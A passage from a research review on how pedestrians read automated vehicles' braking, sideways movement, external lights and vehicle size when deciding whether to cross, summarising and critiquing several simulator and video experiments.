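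An earlier Leeds experiment also found that people cross mostly before a car brakes or after it stops. In *Investigating pedestrians’ crossing behaviour during car deceleration using wireless head mounted display* (2019), Lee, Uttley and colleagues had 14 people cross between two virtual cars travelling 1 to 8 seconds apart. In half of the trials, the second car braked over the last 30 metres before its stopping point. Of the crossings in those trials, 51% came before the braking began, 18% during it and 31% after the car had stopped. The split depends on the range of gaps the researchers chose, but the later data also show fewer crossings during braking. The faster the car had been going, the less often people crossed while it braked, although a faster car had to brake harder, which should have made it easier to see that it was stopping.

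Over three blocks of trials, people increasingly crossed while the car was braking rather than after it had stopped. They were learning how this particular car behaved, and pedestrians who meet the same AVs every day may do so too.

Tian and colleagues attribute the dip to conflicting cues. As a yielding car approaches, the shrinking gap gives pedestrians a reason to wait, while the falling speed gives them a reason to cross. People prefer to cross when one of these cues is clearly favourable, so they go while the gap is still large or wait until the car has almost stopped.

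### Mistaking a slow car for a yielding one

The same 30 people also watched 72 clips from the kerb without crossing. Tian and colleagues made the clips by ending each of the 18 approaches at four different distances. After each clip, the participants said whether the car was stopping for them or keeping its speed and passing.

Participants recognised early braking better than late braking, even though the late-braking car slowed at more than twice the rate. In one pair of clips, each car started at 40 km/h, 6 seconds away, and the picture cut out when it was 12.4 metres from the pedestrian. The rate of change of tau, the optical sign of whether the braking is sufficient, was almost identical (−0.37 and −0.36), but the early-braking car had been slowing for 7.0 seconds and the late-braking car for only 1.8. People seem to use what they have seen over several seconds as well as what they see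 at the end.

Participants also relied heavily on speed. When the car held a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90% at first judged that it was stopping if it started 6 seconds away, compared with 65% if it started 3 seconds away. When the car approached at 25 km/h from 6 seconds away and braked late, about 94% said it was stopping after the first clip, which ended before the car began braking. High scores for recognising gentle braking at low speed are therefore weak evidence that people noticed the braking, because most would have said "stopping" anyway. The error became less common in longer clips, as people could see that the speed was not changing.

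Speed had opposite effects in the two tasks. As in Petzoldt's experiments, people were more willing to cross in front of a faster car when the time to arrival was the same, but they were less likely to think it was stopping. This is the experiment's best evidence that early crossers were not acting on a belief that the car would yield, because speed should then have affected both tasks in the same direction.

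Mistaking a slow car for a yielding one is hazardous for pedestrians who wait and then rely on the car's behaviour. Tian and colleagues advise developers not to have AVs approach pedestrians at a persistently low speed, and to consider an explicit signal that the car is yielding.

In a follow-up experiment, Tzigieras (2025) tested more realistic manoeuvres in the same simulator. Thirty people judged 80 clips of a car that started at 20, 40 or 60 km/h, with braking rates between 0.12 and 4.83 m/s². Besides steady braking and constant speed, the clips included two new patterns. In two-stage braking, the car first slowed very slightly, as when a driver lifts off the accelerator, and then braked properly. In "short slowing", it braked to half its speed and then drove on past the pedestrian.

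During the first stage, when the car slowed by only 0.12 to 0.20 m/s², people's beliefs about whether it was stopping did not differ significantly from their beliefs about a car at constant speed. Pedestrians may therefore learn almost nothing from a human driver's habit of easing off the accelerator. When the car slowed only briefly, people at first judged it much as they judged a car that was starting to yield, and they changed their minds only once it had stopped losing speed. People believed most strongly that the car was stopping when it braked steadily from the start.

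### How quickly people notice braking

Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues (2019), in *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal*, measured how long people take to notice that a car is braking. In two video experiments, they varied the braking rate, braking onset, speed, vehicle size and daylight. Participants watched from the kerb and responded when they saw the car slow down. They reacted sooner when the car braked harder and when it was travelling more slowly. Daylight made no significant difference.

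*A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users* (Trommler, Ackermann and Krems, 2021) gives more detail on these results. At 20 km/h, people also reacted faster when braking began late, and this timing mattered most when braking was gentlest. At 40 km/h, many people failed to notice gentle braking that began late. The effect of vehicle size was inconsistent and changed with the braking rate, but reactions tended to be fastest for medium-sized vehicles when braking began early and for large ones when it began late.

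People take a while to notice even firm braking. In *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* (Sripada, 2020), they took about 2.5 seconds on average to notice that a car travelling at 40 km/h was braking, when it started braking at 3.4 m/s² from 3.5 to 4.5 seconds away. If the braking was constant, the car had by then covered 17 metres and slowed to about 9 km/h.

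Ackermann and colleagues recommend that AVs brake smoothly and early, even though these results seem to favour late, hard braking. The recommendation makes sense because each reaction time started when the car began braking, so it leaves out the time before a late-braking car starts to slow down. Suppose that one car starts braking gently now and people need 3 seconds to notice, while another waits 3.4 seconds and then brakes so hard that people notice after 1 second. The reaction time is shorter for the second car, but people notice the first car's braking 1.4 seconds earlier.

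### How evidence builds up

Psychologists often describe such decisions with a **drift-diffusion model**. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence moment by moment, and the running total rises or falls until it reaches one of two boundaries, each of which stands for a decision:

new total = old total + drift × time elapsed + random noise

The drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and it is high when the evidence is clear. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, because a person needs more evidence to reach a decision when the boundaries are farther apart. The starting point represents expectations, so someone who expects the car to stop begins closer to the boundary for deciding that it will. The non-decision time is the time spent seeing the car and moving a finger or a foot.

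Trommler and colleagues tested the model online with 62 people, who watched videos of a car approaching at 20 or 40 km/h and pressed a button once they had decided whether it was slowing down. It either kept its speed or braked from the start of the video, at 1.5 or 3.5 m/s². These are the estimated drifts:

| Speed | No braking | 1.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.30 | 1.71 | 2.78 |
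| 40 km/h | 3.31 | −1.43 | 1.80 |

A positive drift means that the evidence tends to lead people to the correct answer. The drift was negative for gentle braking at 40 km/h, so the evidence tended to lead people to the wrong answer, that the car was not slowing. At that speed, they also needed slightly more evidence before answering and started with a small bias towards expecting no braking. The estimates are preliminary because Trommler and colleagues had not yet checked how well the model reproduced the observed reaction times and answers.

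A pedestrian's decision to step out needs a more flexible version of the model, because the evidence keeps changing. While the car is far away, the large gap pushes the total evidence towards crossing. As the gap shrinks, the drift weakens or reverses, and it turns positive again when the car is clearly stopping. Pedestrians whose total has not reached the boundary in the first period must usually wait until that later period, which produces the two groups seen in Leeds. Using such models, Pekkanen and colleagues (2022) found support for a separate process by which pedestrians estimate what the car is doing. They did not ask pedestrians for those estimates, and Tian and colleagues designed the judgement task partly to collect them.

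The model has different implications for early, late and hesitant braking:

- **Early braking** supplies favourable evidence from the start. Each second of gentle braking adds little, but the seconds add up, so more people should be ready to cross before the car stops.
- **Late braking** leaves people with no sign of yielding, or with growing evidence against it, for several seconds. The strong evidence then arrives when the car is close and about to stop anyway, so most people should wait for the stop.
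- **Hesitant braking**, in which the car slows, eases off and slows again, pushes the total up, lets it fall back and pushes it up again. People should become more willing to cross, then less, and decide late.

By the end of the pair of 12.4-metre clips from Leeds, the early-braking car would have supplied about 3.6 times as much evidence as the late-braking one, if evidence builds up in proportion to how far tau's rate of change lies above −1, its value when a car is not braking. The true advantage is probably smaller because people may forget older evidence, which Tzigieras's models allow for.

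The results from Tzigieras's short-slowing condition support the prediction about hesitation, since people first believed the car was yielding and then stopped believing it. That condition does not test how people respond when such a car brakes again and stops.

### Which braking feels safe

A pedestrian may recognise that a car is stopping and still dislike the way it stops. Bellet and colleagues (2022) studied this in a French virtual-reality experiment. Twenty younger people (average age 25) and 20 older people (average age 67) wore a headset and, without crossing the road, rated how safe each braking manoeuvre was.

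Both groups considered a stop 5 metres away safer than one 2 metres away. When the car stopped at 5 metres, steady braking, hard-then-gentle braking and gentle-then-hard braking all scored above 80 out of 100 for perceived safety. Over the same braking distance, the order of hard and gentle braking made little difference to the scores.

The emergency stop, which requires 3.5 times the average deceleration from the same speed, scored lower. Older people tolerated both the 5-metre and 2-metre versions better than younger people did, rating the 2-metre version 15 points higher. From inside the car, older people's rating of the 5-metre version fell by 36 points, while younger people's ratings were similar in both positions.

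Bellet and colleagues conclude that older pedestrians have trouble seeing how abrupt the braking is. These participants may instead have judged the outcome, since every car they rated stopped short of them. The ratings therefore measure how people feel about different ways of yielding better than they measure the fear that a car will not yield.

In a Hunan University study, *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence* (Tian, Luo and Tan, 2025), 23 people aged 22 to 29 watched videos of a real car that was travelling at 50 km/h when it was 50 metres away. The car braked mildly, braked aggressively, or began like the mild version and ended like the aggressive one. Throughout the manoeuvre, participants swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross rose or fell. They rated their anxiety and the risk afterwards.

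With no external display, willingness was higher for mild than for aggressive braking during the last two seconds before the car stopped. The difference persisted one second after the stop (*p* = 0.001). Anxiety and perceived risk also rose as braking became more aggressive. People seem to need time to trust that a car that has braked hard will stay stopped.

The mixed pattern is the closest of these manoeuvres to hesitant braking. Three seconds before the stop, people were less willing to cross in front of this car than either of the others, including the aggressive one (*p* = 0.001 for both). Some said afterwards that the car had seemed to be yielding when it first slowed, but had then kept up too much speed. Braking early is therefore not enough if the car does not keep slowing convincingly. Tian, Luo and Tan compared the three styles at nine moments, so some of the weaker differences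 could be due to chance, but these two are strong enough to take seriously.

A German virtual-reality experiment by Dietrich and colleagues (2019) gives more support to firm braking. Thirty people waited while lines of vehicles passed at 30 km/h and one vehicle yielded. That vehicle braked in one of three ways: at a constant rate, hard and early (which the researchers called defensive), or hard and late (aggressive). People started crossing earliest with defensive braking, as Sripada reports. Both the defensive and aggressive versions involved hard braking, so comparing them comes closer than the Leeds comparison to isolating the effect of timing.

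Dietrich and colleagues also varied pitch, the dip of a car's nose when it brakes. The simulated car had no pitch, normal pitch, exaggerated pitch, or pitch that began before the braking. Pitch had little effect overall, although early or exaggerated pitch had more effect when the car braked defensively. Participants disliked the artificial versions and expected the nose to dip in proportion to the braking. These results suggest little benefit in using active suspension to exaggerate an AV's dip.

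### Moving sideways to show yielding

Because people are slow to notice braking, Sripada investigated whether an AV could also show its intention by moving sideways within its lane. The study, conducted at Delft University of Technology in April 2020, ran online because the pandemic had closed the laboratory. Of 945 participants, 638 remained in the analysis after Sripada removed those who had technical problems, had not read the instructions or had taken part more than once.

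Each person was to watch 28 clips of a driverless car approaching at 40 km/h and hold down a key for as long as it felt safe to cross. When the car yielded, it began braking 30 metres away, slowed at 2.74 m/s² and stopped 7.5 metres away. In most clips it also moved 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres to one side, starting 50 or 30 metres away. For half of the participants, the car moved towards them if it was going to yield and away from them if it was going to drive on. For the other half, this was reversed. Half of each group knew in advance that the sideways movement signalled whether the car would yield, but not which direction meant yielding.

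In all four groups, people were more willing to cross when a yielding car moved sideways than when it kept straight. The difference appeared between one and two seconds after braking began and lasted longer when the car moved towards the pedestrian. Starting the sideways movement earlier, before the car braked, had no significant effect.

Movement in either direction made people more willing to cross, and only about 10% of participants could explain it correctly at the end, so these results do not show that people understood the signal. The unexpected movement may only have drawn attention to a car that was already braking. When the car did not yield, the movement did not discourage crossing, and some people thought the car was swerving to avoid them. A pedestrian who believes this might step out in front of an AV that was not going to stop.

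A larger experiment later that year compared the two directions. Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021), in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, recruited 2,000 people and analysed data from 1,104, who watched each of the 28 clips twice. Moving towards the pedestrian to yield and away to drive on was more effective than the opposite. This fits how drivers behaved in 2018, when Fuest and colleagues asked them to show a pedestrian that they would not stop. Most moved about half a metre away. Sideways movement might therefore support braking as a cue, but there is no good evidence that it could replace braking.

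### Testing the advice to brake early and gently

There is strong evidence for braking early from crossings and judgements in Leeds, crossings in Dietrich and colleagues' simulator, and feelings recorded in Hunan. Risto and colleagues (2017), cited by Sripada, also found in observations of real traffic that pedestrians felt comfortable when drivers began slowing early, lost a lot of speed and stopped well short of the crossing. The main evidence against it is that pedestrians react faster to late braking, but those reaction times exclude the seconds before the braking starts.

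The case for braking gently is weaker because it depends on how long the pedestrian can watch the car. In the online test by Trommler and colleagues, people often missed braking at 1.5 m/s² from 40 km/h when they had to decide quickly. In Leeds, a car at the same speed started braking 6 seconds away at only 0.96 m/s², but people still recognised this early braking better than late braking, partly because they could watch it for longer. Gentle braking works when it starts early enough, but there is not always room for it. A car at 40 km/h that is 3 seconds away must brake at about 2 m/s² or more to stop 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian.

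Another drawback of very gentle braking is that the car can roll slowly towards the pedestrian for a long time. People tend to read this as yielding, whether or not the car is going to stop. Very hard braking is easy to see, but it makes pedestrians less willing to cross and more anxious, and it makes younger people in particular feel less safe.

The best-supported design lies between these extremes. The car starts braking early and firmly enough to be noticed, then eases to a stop about 5 metres away. Dietrich and colleagues found that people cross sooner when the car brakes firmly at the start. Bellet and colleagues' ratings suggest that this reduces perceived safety only slightly, provided the car spreads the braking over a reasonable distance. No single experiment has compared this design with early, gentle braking while keeping braking onset and stopping distance the same and measuring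 both recognition and comfort.

Most of this evidence also concerns a car driving straight ahead. Harkin notes in *Interaction at Intersections* that research on braking as a signal has largely used relatively simple manoeuvres. Braking is more ambiguous when a car is turning, because it may be slowing for the corner without yielding to anyone. In *What to rely on* (2023), a video experiment with turning AVs, the car's motion and distance were still the main influences on crossing decisions. The turn indicator can add to the confusion, because it normally means only that the car will turn, but participants in the larger Delft experiment considered it an intuitive sign that the car would yield.

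## Experiments that vary vehicle size and yielding together

Most braking experiments used a single ordinary car, and most experiments on vehicle size used vehicles that never slowed down, so they leave open how much size still matters to a pedestrian once a vehicle starts to yield. Four teams each varied both factors in one experiment and published their full results between 2019 and 2022. They showed people vehicles of two or three sizes, which yielded in some trials and drove on in others.

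Researchers can also use this design to test for an **interaction**, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. Size and yielding would interact if people were equally willing to cross in front of a stopping bus and a stopping car, but much warier of a bus that kept its speed than of a car that did the same.

### Walking in front of small, medium and large AVs

Only the Seoul experiment in *Gentlemen on the Road* had people walk. Lee, Rhee, Ryu and Hahn gave participants a wireless headset and asked them to cross a virtual one-lane road at a zebra crossing, with a coin on the far side. They had 20 seconds to cross. An AV came round a corner from the left or right. It was a compact car, a medium-sized saloon or van, or a truck, and it drove past without yielding, yielded slowly or yielded fast.

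The table shows the average number of seconds from the start point to the far side, including any time spent waiting. The averages in the last row and column give each condition equal weight.

| AV size | No yielding | Slow yielding | Fast yielding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10.63 | 9.70 | 8.54 | 9.62 |
| Medium | 9.61 | 9.14 | 9.04 | 9.26 |
| Small | 10.00 | 8.92 | 8.38 | 9.10 |
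| Average | 10.08 | 9.25 | 8.65 | |

People crossed about 1.4 seconds sooner when the AV yielded fast than when it did not yield, and about 0.5 seconds sooner in front of small AVs than large ones. Individual times varied far more, from under 1 second to almost 20. The overall standard deviation was 4.2 seconds, so the yielding difference is about 0.34 standard deviations and the size difference about 0.12. The researchers reported no significance test for crossing times, so the size difference in particular could easily be chance. The yielding difference was 2.1 seconds with the large AV, 0.6 with the medium one and 1.6 with the small one, so it did not change steadily with size.

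Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract reports 39 participants, but the methods section reports 37. The overall average crossing time is 8.76 seconds, but seven of the nine conditions have a longer average, so most of the trials would have to come from the other two.

The braking settings also conflict with the description of the two yielding styles. According to the description, the fast-yielding AV slowed as soon as it detected the pedestrian and stopped further away than the slow-yielding one. But its settings had it detecting people at only 4.5 metres, compared with 7 metres for the slow-yielding AV, so it would have started braking later. It also had twice the "brake power" (6.0 against 3.0, with no units). If those figures are in m/s², an AV at its top speed of 19 km/h would have stopped a little over 2 metres from the pedestrian in both conditions, but according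 to the procedure, both AVs stopped at 0.5 metres. "Fast yielding" could therefore mean early, firm braking or late, hard braking, and pedestrians respond differently to the two.

In interviews, participants rated the influence of yielding on their crossing at 4.05 on a five-point scale and the influence of size at 3.40, a difference of almost one standard deviation. They said that they could cross at an easy pace when the AV stopped quickly, but that when it stopped slowly, they needed longer to work out whether it was yielding to them.

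Large AVs made people more careful, but some rushed across before the truck arrived, while others waited until it had gone. One participant, who had been in a car accident as a child, waited for every vehicle to pass. These opposite reactions partly cancel out in an average, and they may explain why crossing times varied most when the AV was large and either did not yield or yielded slowly. Some participants found the small AVs more threatening because they seemed to approach faster, which fits the size-speed bias.

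### Six patterns of head turning

The headset also recorded the direction of each person's head every 200 milliseconds. The Seoul team wanted to group similar recordings, but people crossed at different speeds, so the same glance could come 2 seconds into one recording and 5 seconds into another. A moment-by-moment comparison would treat that glance as different behaviour in each recording.

**Dynamic time warping** avoids this by stretching or compressing parts of the recordings until they line up as closely as possible. In its basic form, it takes the head angles *a*₁, *a*₂, … from one recording and *b*₁, *b*₂, … from another, and fills in a grid of costs:

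cost(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + the smallest of cost(i−1, j), cost(i, j−1) and cost(i−1, j−1)

The cost in the final cell measures how different the two recordings are once their timing no longer matters. The team used a smoothed version of this measure in k-means clustering. That algorithm starts with a set number of typical patterns, assigns each recording to the nearest one, recalculates each pattern as the average of its recordings, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The team obtained six patterns from 248 recordings, and three experts described them:

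| Pattern | AV appears | AV approaches | AV stops | AV waits or passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead |
| 2 | Slightly away | Slightly away | Ahead | Ahead |
| 3 | Towards it, then away | Away | Away | Away |
| 4 | Towards it, then away | Away | Away | Towards it |
| 5 | Towards it | Towards it, then away | Away | Towards it |
| 6 | Towards it | Towards it | Away | Away |

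In the first two patterns, people kept their heads within 55 degrees of straight ahead. The share of recordings with one of these two patterns was:

| AV size | No yielding | Slow yielding | Fast yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57% | 63% | 60% |
| Small | 23% | 52% | 14% |

People mostly faced forward when the AV was large, whatever it did. With small AVs, they turned their heads much more, except when the AV yielded slowly. This contradicts the paper's abstract, according to which people changed head direction most often when a large AV did not yield.

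The experts interpreted looking away from the AV as high trust and looking towards it as low trust, which is doubtful. People may look away from a stopping AV to check for traffic from the other side, as the researchers suggest for fast yielding. People facing forward may also be watching the AV from the corner of their eye, where a tall truck is easy to see, and the headset did not track their eyes. The paper also gives two conflicting rules for which angles count as left and right, and its written descriptions of some patterns differ from its table. The clusters show that people's checking behaviour varied with the AV's size and movement, but they are weak evidence about trust.

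### How long people feel safe

Researchers from Delft and Munich used a more direct measure in a virtual-reality experiment published in 2019. Twenty-eight people, aged about 25 on average, stood beside a two-lane city road with no zebra crossing and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The approaching vehicles were a Smart Fortwo, a BMW Z4 sports car and a Ford F150 pickup, all with the same engine sound.

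The vehicles travelled at 50 km/h. A yielding vehicle started to brake 35 metres from the participant, slowed at 3.5 m/s², stopped 7.5 metres away and waited for 3.5 seconds. Each participant encountered about 340 vehicles in half an hour, of which one in seven or eight yielded. In most trials the vehicles carried one of four external displays. The size results below are averaged over trials with and without displays, because the effect of size did not differ significantly between them.

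| Vehicle | Feel-safe time, not yielding | Feel-safe time, yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Smart | 20.3% | 73.7% |
| BMW Z4 | 18.8% | 73.0% |
| Ford F150 | 15.5% | 72.2% |

Vehicle size had a significant effect when the vehicle did not yield (*p* = 0.001, partial eta squared 0.22). The pickup differed significantly from both cars, which did not differ from each other. When the vehicle yielded, the overall effect of size was not significant (*p* = 0.079), although a test for a steady decline from small to large just reached significance (*p* = 0.048).

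In seconds, vehicle size had almost the same effect whether or not the vehicle yielded. Participants felt safe for about 0.17 seconds less with the pickup than with the Smart when the vehicles did not yield, and for about 0.13 seconds less when they did. The gap in percentages shrinks more, from 4.8 points to 1.5, largely because the periods differ in length. A vehicle that kept its speed took 3.62 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, whereas the period for a yielding vehicle, including its wait, lasted 8.42 seconds. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that yielding removes the effect of size.

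Yielding also affected when people felt safe. With no display, about half of the participants pressed the button when the vehicle was 50 metres away. At around 20 metres, fewer than 10% were still pressing it, even when the vehicle was braking. The share rose again as the vehicle came to a stop. The same dip appeared in the Leeds crossings.

### Rating a small car and a bus

*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, an online study by Lau, Jipp and Oehl of the German Aerospace Center, is the largest of the four experiments. It also has a stronger size contrast, with one AV modelled on the BMW i3, a small electric car, and the other on a Mercedes-Benz city bus. The 149 participants, aged 19 to 71, watched 12 short videos of an AV approaching through a shared space, where no signs determine who goes first.

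Each video began with the AV 32.5 metres away, travelling at 30 km/h. In the yielding videos, it slowed to 20 km/h between 25 and 15 metres, then braked harder, and was moving at just 2 km/h when the video ended 11 metres from the viewer. In the other videos, it was still doing 30 km/h at that point. A light band under the windscreen was off, steadily lit to show that the vehicle was automated, or pulsing to show that it would yield. After each video, participants answered on scales from 1 to 7:

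| Measure | Yielding | Not yielding | Small AV | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to cross | 4.59 | 2.46 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Trust | 4.27 | 2.46 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived safety | 4.40 | 3.03 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Yielding raised willingness to cross by 2.13 points, about 15 times the difference between the small AV and the bus. Partial eta squared was 0.63 for yielding and 0.04 for size. The effect of size on willingness was statistically significant. The reported *p*-value of 0.006 appears to be one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.011. Size did not interact significantly with yielding or the light on any of the three measures.

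Participants saw the bus as more dangerous than the small AV. At the end, they rated the bus 3.99 for "threatening" and 3.81 for "dangerous", compared with 2.77 and 2.79 for the small AV. They also rated the bus as closer, although both vehicles stopped at the same distance.

The wording of the questions helps to explain why participants did not rate a more threatening vehicle as less safe. They rated their trust in the vehicle to stop for them, and a bus is not obviously less likely to stop than a car. The safety question was whether the vehicle's behaviour was "safety-enhancing", so a participant could be frightened of the bus and still agree that it had braked well. An earlier study by the same group, which Lau and colleagues cite, found that people perceived a smaller AV as safer than a larger one. The null result in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how safe people feel next to a bus.

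One of the exclusions probably increased the measured effect of yielding. Lau and colleagues removed 29 people who had not noticed changes in the vehicles' movement or were not sure they had. This is a sensible check in an online experiment, but it leaves out people who paid little attention to braking, and some pedestrians on a street are like them.

### When the light is wrong

In two of the 12 videos, the light pulsed to signal that the AV would yield, but the AV did not slow down. The table gives average willingness to cross in these two videos and in the ones most useful for comparison.

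| Movement | Light | Small AV | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Off | 3.96 | 3.78 |
| Braking | Pulsing | 5.75 | 5.67 |
| Constant speed | Off | 1.89 | 1.66 |
| Constant speed | Steady | 2.22 | 1.89 |
| Constant speed | Pulsing (false) | 3.55 | 3.54 |

The false signal made people almost as willing to cross in front of an AV that was not braking as in front of one that was braking with no light. They saw only about one pulse of the light, because it started at 25 metres and pulsed roughly once every 1.5 seconds, and the video ended when the AV was 1.3 seconds away.

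Perceived safety rose too. For the bus at constant speed, it was 2.37 with the light off, 2.97 with the steady light and 3.73 with the false signal. For the small AV, it was 2.37, 3.17 and 3.58, although the increase from 3.17 to 3.58 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants differed widely in their willingness to cross when the signal was false, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 when the light was off. Some seem to have trusted the light and others the vehicle's movement. People who said the light had helped them decide were also much more willing to cross (correlations of 0.81 for the small AV and 0.73 for the bus).

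With the false signal, willingness was the same for both vehicles to within 0.01 points. The ratings therefore provide no evidence that pedestrians check more carefully before trusting a light on a bus, even though a mistake would be more dangerous. However, participants had learned what the lights meant from tutorial videos just before the experiment, and they took part at home, where believing the lights carried no risk.

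### Size mixed with novelty

The other experiment compared two cars that differ in character as well as size. To choose them, Dey, Martens and colleagues (2017) asked more than 100 people to rate photographs of ten cars for friendliness, power and how futuristic they looked (*The Impact of Vehicle Appearance and Vehicle Behavior on Pedestrian Interaction*). The researchers picked the Renault Twizy, a tiny electric two-seater, as friendly and futuristic, and the BMW 3 Series saloon as aggressive and ordinary. Both were white, so that colour would not affect the results.

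They filmed each car from the kerb as it drove past at 50 km/h or braked gradually to a stop, and cut the videos off at different distances. One group of participants saw a driver in a high-visibility jacket, while the other saw a car that seemed to drive itself because the driver was hidden inside a car seat costume. Participants rated their willingness to cross on a five-point scale.

The full results, from 60 people, appear in Dey, Martens and colleagues (2019), *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation*. The videos ended with the car between 45 and 1.5 metres from the viewer. At every distance, whether the car yielded had the most influence on willingness to cross, for both cars, and whether it seemed to have a driver made no significant difference. Willingness differed between the two cars only at certain distances where their movement did not make clear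 whether they would yield.

That result fits the idea that appearance matters when intent is ambiguous, but it is hard to attribute to size because the smaller car also looked futuristic. People had less confidence in it than in the larger car. If its small size made people bolder and its futuristic look made them warier, the two effects would have partly cancelled out, and either could be larger than the overall difference between the cars.

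Interviews with the first 44 participants support the first half of that explanation. Between 57% and 70% of each group said that the car's appearance had affected their decision, and most of them meant its size. About three-quarters or more said that its looks, apart from size, had not mattered. They preferred the small car because they thought they could get out of its way more quickly; fear and misjudged arrival times had little to do with it. They were right, but the difference is only about 0.2 seconds at a normal walking pace. A Twizy is about 1.2 metres wide and a 3 Series about 1.8 metres, so if both drive along the middle of the lane, a pedestrian has 0.3 metres less to walk to clear the Twizy.

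Another experiment with an unusual vehicle found a similar difference between feelings and intentions. In *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019) showed 55 people 360-degree videos of an automated shuttle or a conventional vehicle on the Delft campus, approaching at 10 or 20 km/h with a time gap of 2 or 4 seconds. Vehicle type affected how much risk people perceived, but not whether they intended to cross. The time gap and the presence of a zebra crossing did affect their intentions. The researchers did not vary yielding, and the shuttle differed from the conventional vehicle in shape and familiarity as well as size.

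### Automated trucks

More recent studies have used larger vehicles but have not varied how they yield. In a virtual port built by Che and colleagues, 33 people crossed in front of platoons of small or large AVs. They waited longer and accepted larger gaps when the AVs were large. This result agrees with the older studies of gap acceptance and extends them to much bigger AVs.

The design does not show when this caution matters most. Che and colleagues also varied the weather, daylight, obstructions to the view and time pressure. Together with vehicle size, these factors have 48 possible combinations, but participants met only eight. This makes it difficult to tell whether the effect of size changes in fog, for example, or when people are in a hurry. That would be useful to know in a port, where the researchers found that time pressure made people less careful and obstructed views reduced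 their safety margins.

*Wait or cross?* reports a much larger experiment by members of the same group, in which 603 people watched a virtual platoon of nine automated trucks pass at a constant 20 km/h. Each truck was 9.5 metres long, 2.8 metres wide and 4.1 metres high. The time between trucks grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and participants pressed a button at the last moment when they felt safe to cross. On average they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, though about 10% accepted 3 seconds or less.

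This looks cautious next to the 3.57 seconds that Petzoldt's students accepted in front of a car at 30 km/h, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The truck researchers describe the gaps as headways, which traffic engineers normally measure from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. If they did so here, the average gap includes the 1.7 seconds that a 9.5-metre truck takes to pass at 20 km/h. That leaves about 3.6 seconds of empty road, almost the same as the students accepted. The experiment had no platoon of cars for comparison, so it cannot show whether people demand more room from trucks. It does show how vehicle length can matter in a platoon, since a 2-second headway at 20 km/h leaves only 1.6 metres between trucks.

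In this experiment, trust in automated trucks had only a small, indirect link with crossing. People who trusted the trucks more did not directly accept shorter gaps (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where 0 means no relationship). They did perceive slightly less risk (−0.17), and people who perceived more risk waited for longer gaps (0.49). The trucks never yielded, so participants had no reason to rely on them to stop. Trust could matter more when trucks do yield.

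Few comparable studies cover automated buses and shuttles, and none of these experiments included a small delivery vehicle. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of external displays on multi-lane streets, lists the difference between a car and a truck among the factors it left out. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* describes a shuttle with a concealed driver, built for research on automated public transport. Researchers could use such a vehicle to repeat the comparison at full size.

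### Comparing the results

The first four experiments in the table varied both size and yielding. The last two varied only the vehicle.

| Experiment | People | Vehicles | Braking | Measure | Effect of yielding | Effect of size or type | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gentlemen on the Road* | 37 or 39 | Compact car, medium car or van, truck | None, slow, fast | Crossing time, head direction, interviews | About 1.4 s faster with fast yielding; not tested | About 0.5 s faster with small AVs; not tested | Not tested for crossing time |
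| Delft and Munich (2019) | 28 | Smart, BMW Z4, Ford F150 | None, or 3.5 m/s² from 35 m | Time holding a "feel safe" button | Large; people felt safe again as the vehicle stopped | 4.8 points without yielding, 1.5 with it | Similar effects when converted to seconds |
| Lau and colleagues | 149 | Small car, bus | None, or two-stage braking | Ratings after each video | 2.13 points on willingness | 0.14 points on willingness; none found on trust or perceived safety | Not significant |
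| Dey and colleagues | 60 | Renault Twizy, BMW 3 Series | None, or gradual stop | Willingness at set distances | Dominant | Only at some distances, mixed with novelty | Appearance mattered where intent was unclear |
| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues | 55 | Shuttle, conventional vehicle | Not varied | Crossing intention, perceived risk | Not tested | On perceived risk only | Not tested |
| Che and colleagues | 33 | Small and large platoons | Not varied | Accepted gap, waiting time | Not tested | Larger gaps and longer waits for large vehicles | Not tested |

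Yielding had a larger effect than vehicle size wherever researchers compared the two. Most of the size effects were small increases in caution around larger vehicles, and they were clearer in people's behaviour and intentions than in their ratings of trust.

### Why size has less effect than yielding

This is partly because the experiments varied the vehicles' movement greatly but their size only moderately. When the videos by Lau and colleagues ended, the AV that kept its speed was 1.3 seconds from the viewer. The yielding AV, at 2 km/h, would have needed almost 20 seconds to reach the viewer, so even someone who did not believe it was yielding would have had plenty of time to cross.

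The size contrast was visually much weaker. A BMW i3 is about 1.8 metres wide and a city bus about 2.5 metres. With a fixed looming threshold, that difference adds about half a second to a 3-second gap. Kadali and Vedagiri found a similar difference at the Indian crossings they filmed, where the average safety margin was 3.50 seconds in front of trucks and 3.04 seconds in front of cars. Half a second can decide whether someone crosses in busy traffic, but it is tiny compared with the change that a yielding vehicle makes.

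The 15 to 1 ratio in willingness therefore depends on the vehicles and manoeuvres the researchers chose, and does not mean that pedestrians in general care 15 times as much about yielding as about size. A more useful measure would be how much earlier a bus must start braking than a car for people to be equally willing to cross in front of either. None of the four experiments measured this, because each used too few braking patterns.

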